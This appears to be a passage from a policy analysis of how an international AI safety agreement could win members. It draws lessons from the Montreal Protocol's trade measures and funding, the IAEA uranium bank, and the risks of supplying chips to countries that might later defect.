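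Scher and colleagues see no point in an agreement without China, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. They expect nearly all other states to follow if the United States and China lead, and they expect some holdouts to face economic sanctions. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### How the Montreal Protocol won its members

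The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for using trade to bring countries into a demanding treaty. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Countries outside the treaty stood to lose both suppliers and customers. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop buying the main CFCs from non-members in 1990, to stop selling to them in 1993, and to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. But members could exempt a country that had not signed if it met the same limits and supplied data to prove it. When members later added another chemical, a country that had not accepted the new limit counted as an outsider only for that chemical.

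Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that members never had to impose these trade restrictions because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because a ban would keep CFC production from moving abroad, which gave members a reason to carry it out. A threat to withhold ordinary AI chips is less credible, because the seller loses revenue and other members may gain little. Members of an AI agreement would have a better reason to carry out the threat if the chips could train a system dangerous to them too.

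The Montreal Protocol used help as well as threats to bring in developing countries. It gave them ten more years than rich countries to phase out CFCs, but held them to the same final limits. China and India still stayed out until the rich members offered money and help with replacement technology. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced this help.

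The Multilateral Fund reports that its first three-year budget was $160 million and its second was $510 million. It has since given $4.5 billion in grants and helped 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. A study of Thailand, India and South Korea by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that trade restrictions and assistance complemented each other when a treaty combined them.

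Few rival suppliers stayed outside the treaty, partly because it could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. The Soviet Union joined early. According to Barrett, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A company that kept making CFCs in a non-member country would have lost customers each time another country joined.

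Unlike the suppliers that supported the ozone treaty early, Huawei can profit by staying outside an AI agreement and replacing American companies that stop selling to a country. Barrett calls the conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable, because ozone loss harmed every country and the substitutes were fairly cheap. Governments disagree much more about how dangerous advanced AI is. The treaty is therefore good evidence for combining trade threats with time, money and the early support of suppliers, but weak evidence that threats would work without them.

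The ozone treaty also gives a practical reason to doubt Trager and colleagues' import ban. Its members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, but experts decided this was impracticable and members never adopted it. A customs officer would find it at least as hard to tell whether an uncertified AI model had helped design a car as to tell whether a product had been made with CFCs. Members of an AI agreement could more easily ban AI services sold directly from an uncertified country.

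### Insurance against a cut-off

A country may reject even a good offer if it expects the supplier to cut it off later. Brazil looked beyond American suppliers in the 1970s after the United States stopped guaranteeing its nuclear fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, now has a reserve in Kazakhstan for such cases. It holds low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel. The IAEA's board decided to create this bank in December 2010. Governments and other donors gave $150 million, enough to cover the bank's estimated costs for 20 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*.

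According to the IAEA, a country can apply to the bank for uranium if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. It must accept comprehensive inspections, and the agency's latest report must have found that the country diverted no declared nuclear material. It pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria, so the country does not have to win a political vote.

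For the promise to be credible, the state that originally supplied the uranium should also have no veto over its release, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). Otherwise, that state could block the deliveries that the bank exists to guarantee.

No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody can say how well it would work or how many governments it has reassured. It also offers nothing to a government that wants enrichment technology for a weapon.

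A computing bank would be harder to build than the fuel bank. Uranium keeps for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so stockpiling them in a warehouse would make little sense. The bank would need working data centres that rent out their capacity in normal times and can reassign it to a member that loses supply. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, the fuel bank's $150 million would buy 4,800 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That might support a ministry or a national research programme, but not Malaysia's data-centre industry.

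Many members might also need the bank at once. Insurance is cheapest when customers suffer losses at different times, but the American rule of November 2026 added five countries on the same day.

American law would be the largest obstacle. It covers advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, so Washington would have to promise in advance not to block anyone who met the bank's criteria. The bank should also have sites in several countries and enough spare parts to keep running, and no single government should be able to switch off its chips remotely. The bank would need models too, since the June 2026 cut-off involved Anthropic's models rather than chips. Open-weight models would be the easiest to include, while companies would probably resist handing over the weights of their best closed models.

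Even partial insurance could change a country's choice. In the earlier example, a 25% risk of losing 10 lowered the value of membership from 8 to 5.5, so the weak rival's offer of 6 became better. If the bank could replace 60% of the loss, the expected loss would fall from 2.5 to 1. Membership would then be worth 7, more than the rival's offer, and the country would join.

### Which choices would make states join?

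Each design choice changes the value of joining (J), the rival's offer (R) or the penalty for staying neutral (d).

**Open accession criteria** raise J with little downside, because a government can see what it must do and has less reason to fear an arbitrary refusal. An agreement could go further, following the ozone treaty's exemption, and supply any country that follows the rules, whether or not it signs. This would suit governments that don't want to be seen choosing a side. It would also help with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join most treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

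If published criteria required Washington to supply chips to every country that passed inspection, it could not also demand investments or military help in return, as it has been able to do in the Gulf.

Who writes the criteria matters too. Barrett recalls that many countries without a seat on the UN Security Council were angry when Britain brought climate change there. A council of only the United States and China could cause similar resentment, even among governments that accepted the limits. Trager and colleagues would put states with less advanced AI industries on the board of their proposed organisation, which might raise J for Brazil or Indonesia without giving them more chips.

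**Graduated penalties** raise d in steps, so the supplier can see whether states are joining or turning to the rival before it drives several away at once. Barrett adds that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. The ozone treaty gave countries more than two years' notice of its first trade ban and more than five years' notice of the second, while the November 2026 chip rule took effect after three days. But long notice also gives a country time to arrange Chinese supply, so giving long notice will become riskier as Huawei's output grows.

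**Finance** raises J most in countries such as Kenya, where export law is not the main obstacle. An agreement that paid for computing would give Kenya a benefit it could lose. If the aim were to build data centres, the amounts would have to be much larger than they were for CFCs. All the Multilateral Fund's grants since 1991 would pay for about 150 megawatts of data centres at the Abu Dhabi campus's expected cost per megawatt. The money would go further if it paid for computing time, electricity connections and trained staff. Trager and colleagues' proposal to monitor companies on behalf of poorer governments would reduce the cost of complying.

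**Remote access** lets a country use chips without owning them. The chips can stay where inspectors can see them, and the provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. That power also makes renting unattractive to a government like Brazil's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad to reduce governments' demand for their own advanced computing. This might satisfy a health ministry that wants a working service. A government worried about political control would also need insurance like the computing bank.

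Scher and colleagues' draft would let non-members rent monitored chips. This lowers d, so fewer states would join to get computing, but fewer would have to turn to the rival for it. That is a reasonable trade-off if the agreement's purpose is to prevent dangerous training, because inspectors could still see what the renters are doing. The coalition could stop renting to non-members if too many states used the option to avoid joining.

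**Bans on buying from rivals** are better left out of an AI safety agreement because they lower J for every state that wants two suppliers. They are also unnecessary for safety if members must declare all their large clusters, since inspectors could monitor a Huawei cluster in Malaysia under the same rules as an Nvidia one. A ban would help mainly if the aim were to deprive Huawei of customers, but Huawei already sells almost all its AI chips in China.

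**Bringing the rival supplier in first** would do the most to lower R. If China also refused to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, those countries would have almost nowhere else to buy them. Soviet cooperation had a similar effect on nuclear sales.

China would need a good reason to give up its role as the alternative supplier. Scher and colleagues' draft would give it normal access to chips that the United States now withholds, although the United States could still veto its purchases of chipmaking tools. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting such a bargain.

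A narrower deal might be easier to reach. The two suppliers could refuse to equip very large clusters that inspectors cannot enter, but compete freely for all other sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members did something similar when they restricted sales of the most sensitive plants but still competed to sell reactors. China would lose few sales, since it cannot yet equip many such clusters abroad. Countries outside the deal could still buy the smaller systems that most of them want.

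### Could generous access arm a future defector?

A country could join the agreement, collect its chips and leave. O'Keefe himself warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a member defect with computing hardware and model weights. In a similar case, India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Each delivery also reduces the supplier's leverage.

A computing cluster can become more dangerous after delivery as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third every year. If that continued for three years, a cluster could do training that today takes 27 times as much computing. A supplier might therefore approve a cluster because it was too small to be dangerous and regret it later. Smuggling adds to the risk, and the Carnegie Endowment warned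 in 2025 that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow it to continue on a large scale.

Suppliers can share technology generously and still control some of what they supply. Scher and colleagues would approve chip sales to members fairly freely but treat chipmaking tools much more cautiously, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones after its government leaves the agreement. A supplier could also deliver chips in instalments, each after an inspection, and let members use the most capable models without sending them the weights. Canada supplied India's reactor on a promise of peaceful use, without international inspections, but an AI agreement could require inspections before the first delivery.

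Strict denial has its own risks. A country that fills its data centres with smuggled or Chinese chips has not agreed to inspections. Carnegie also warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets.

But the case for generosity depends on inspections that work. Scher and colleagues think engineers may need two to five years to develop chips that can prove how their owners use them, even if a government tries to cheat. Until then, inspectors need access to the buildings that house the chips, and a government can expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

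The objection is therefore strong for chipmaking tools, the weights of dangerous models and very large clusters in countries that might withdraw. It is much weaker for rented computing and for small clusters that inspectors can visit, which would satisfy most outsiders. The UAE and Malaysia want far more computing, so they would have to accept the closest inspection.
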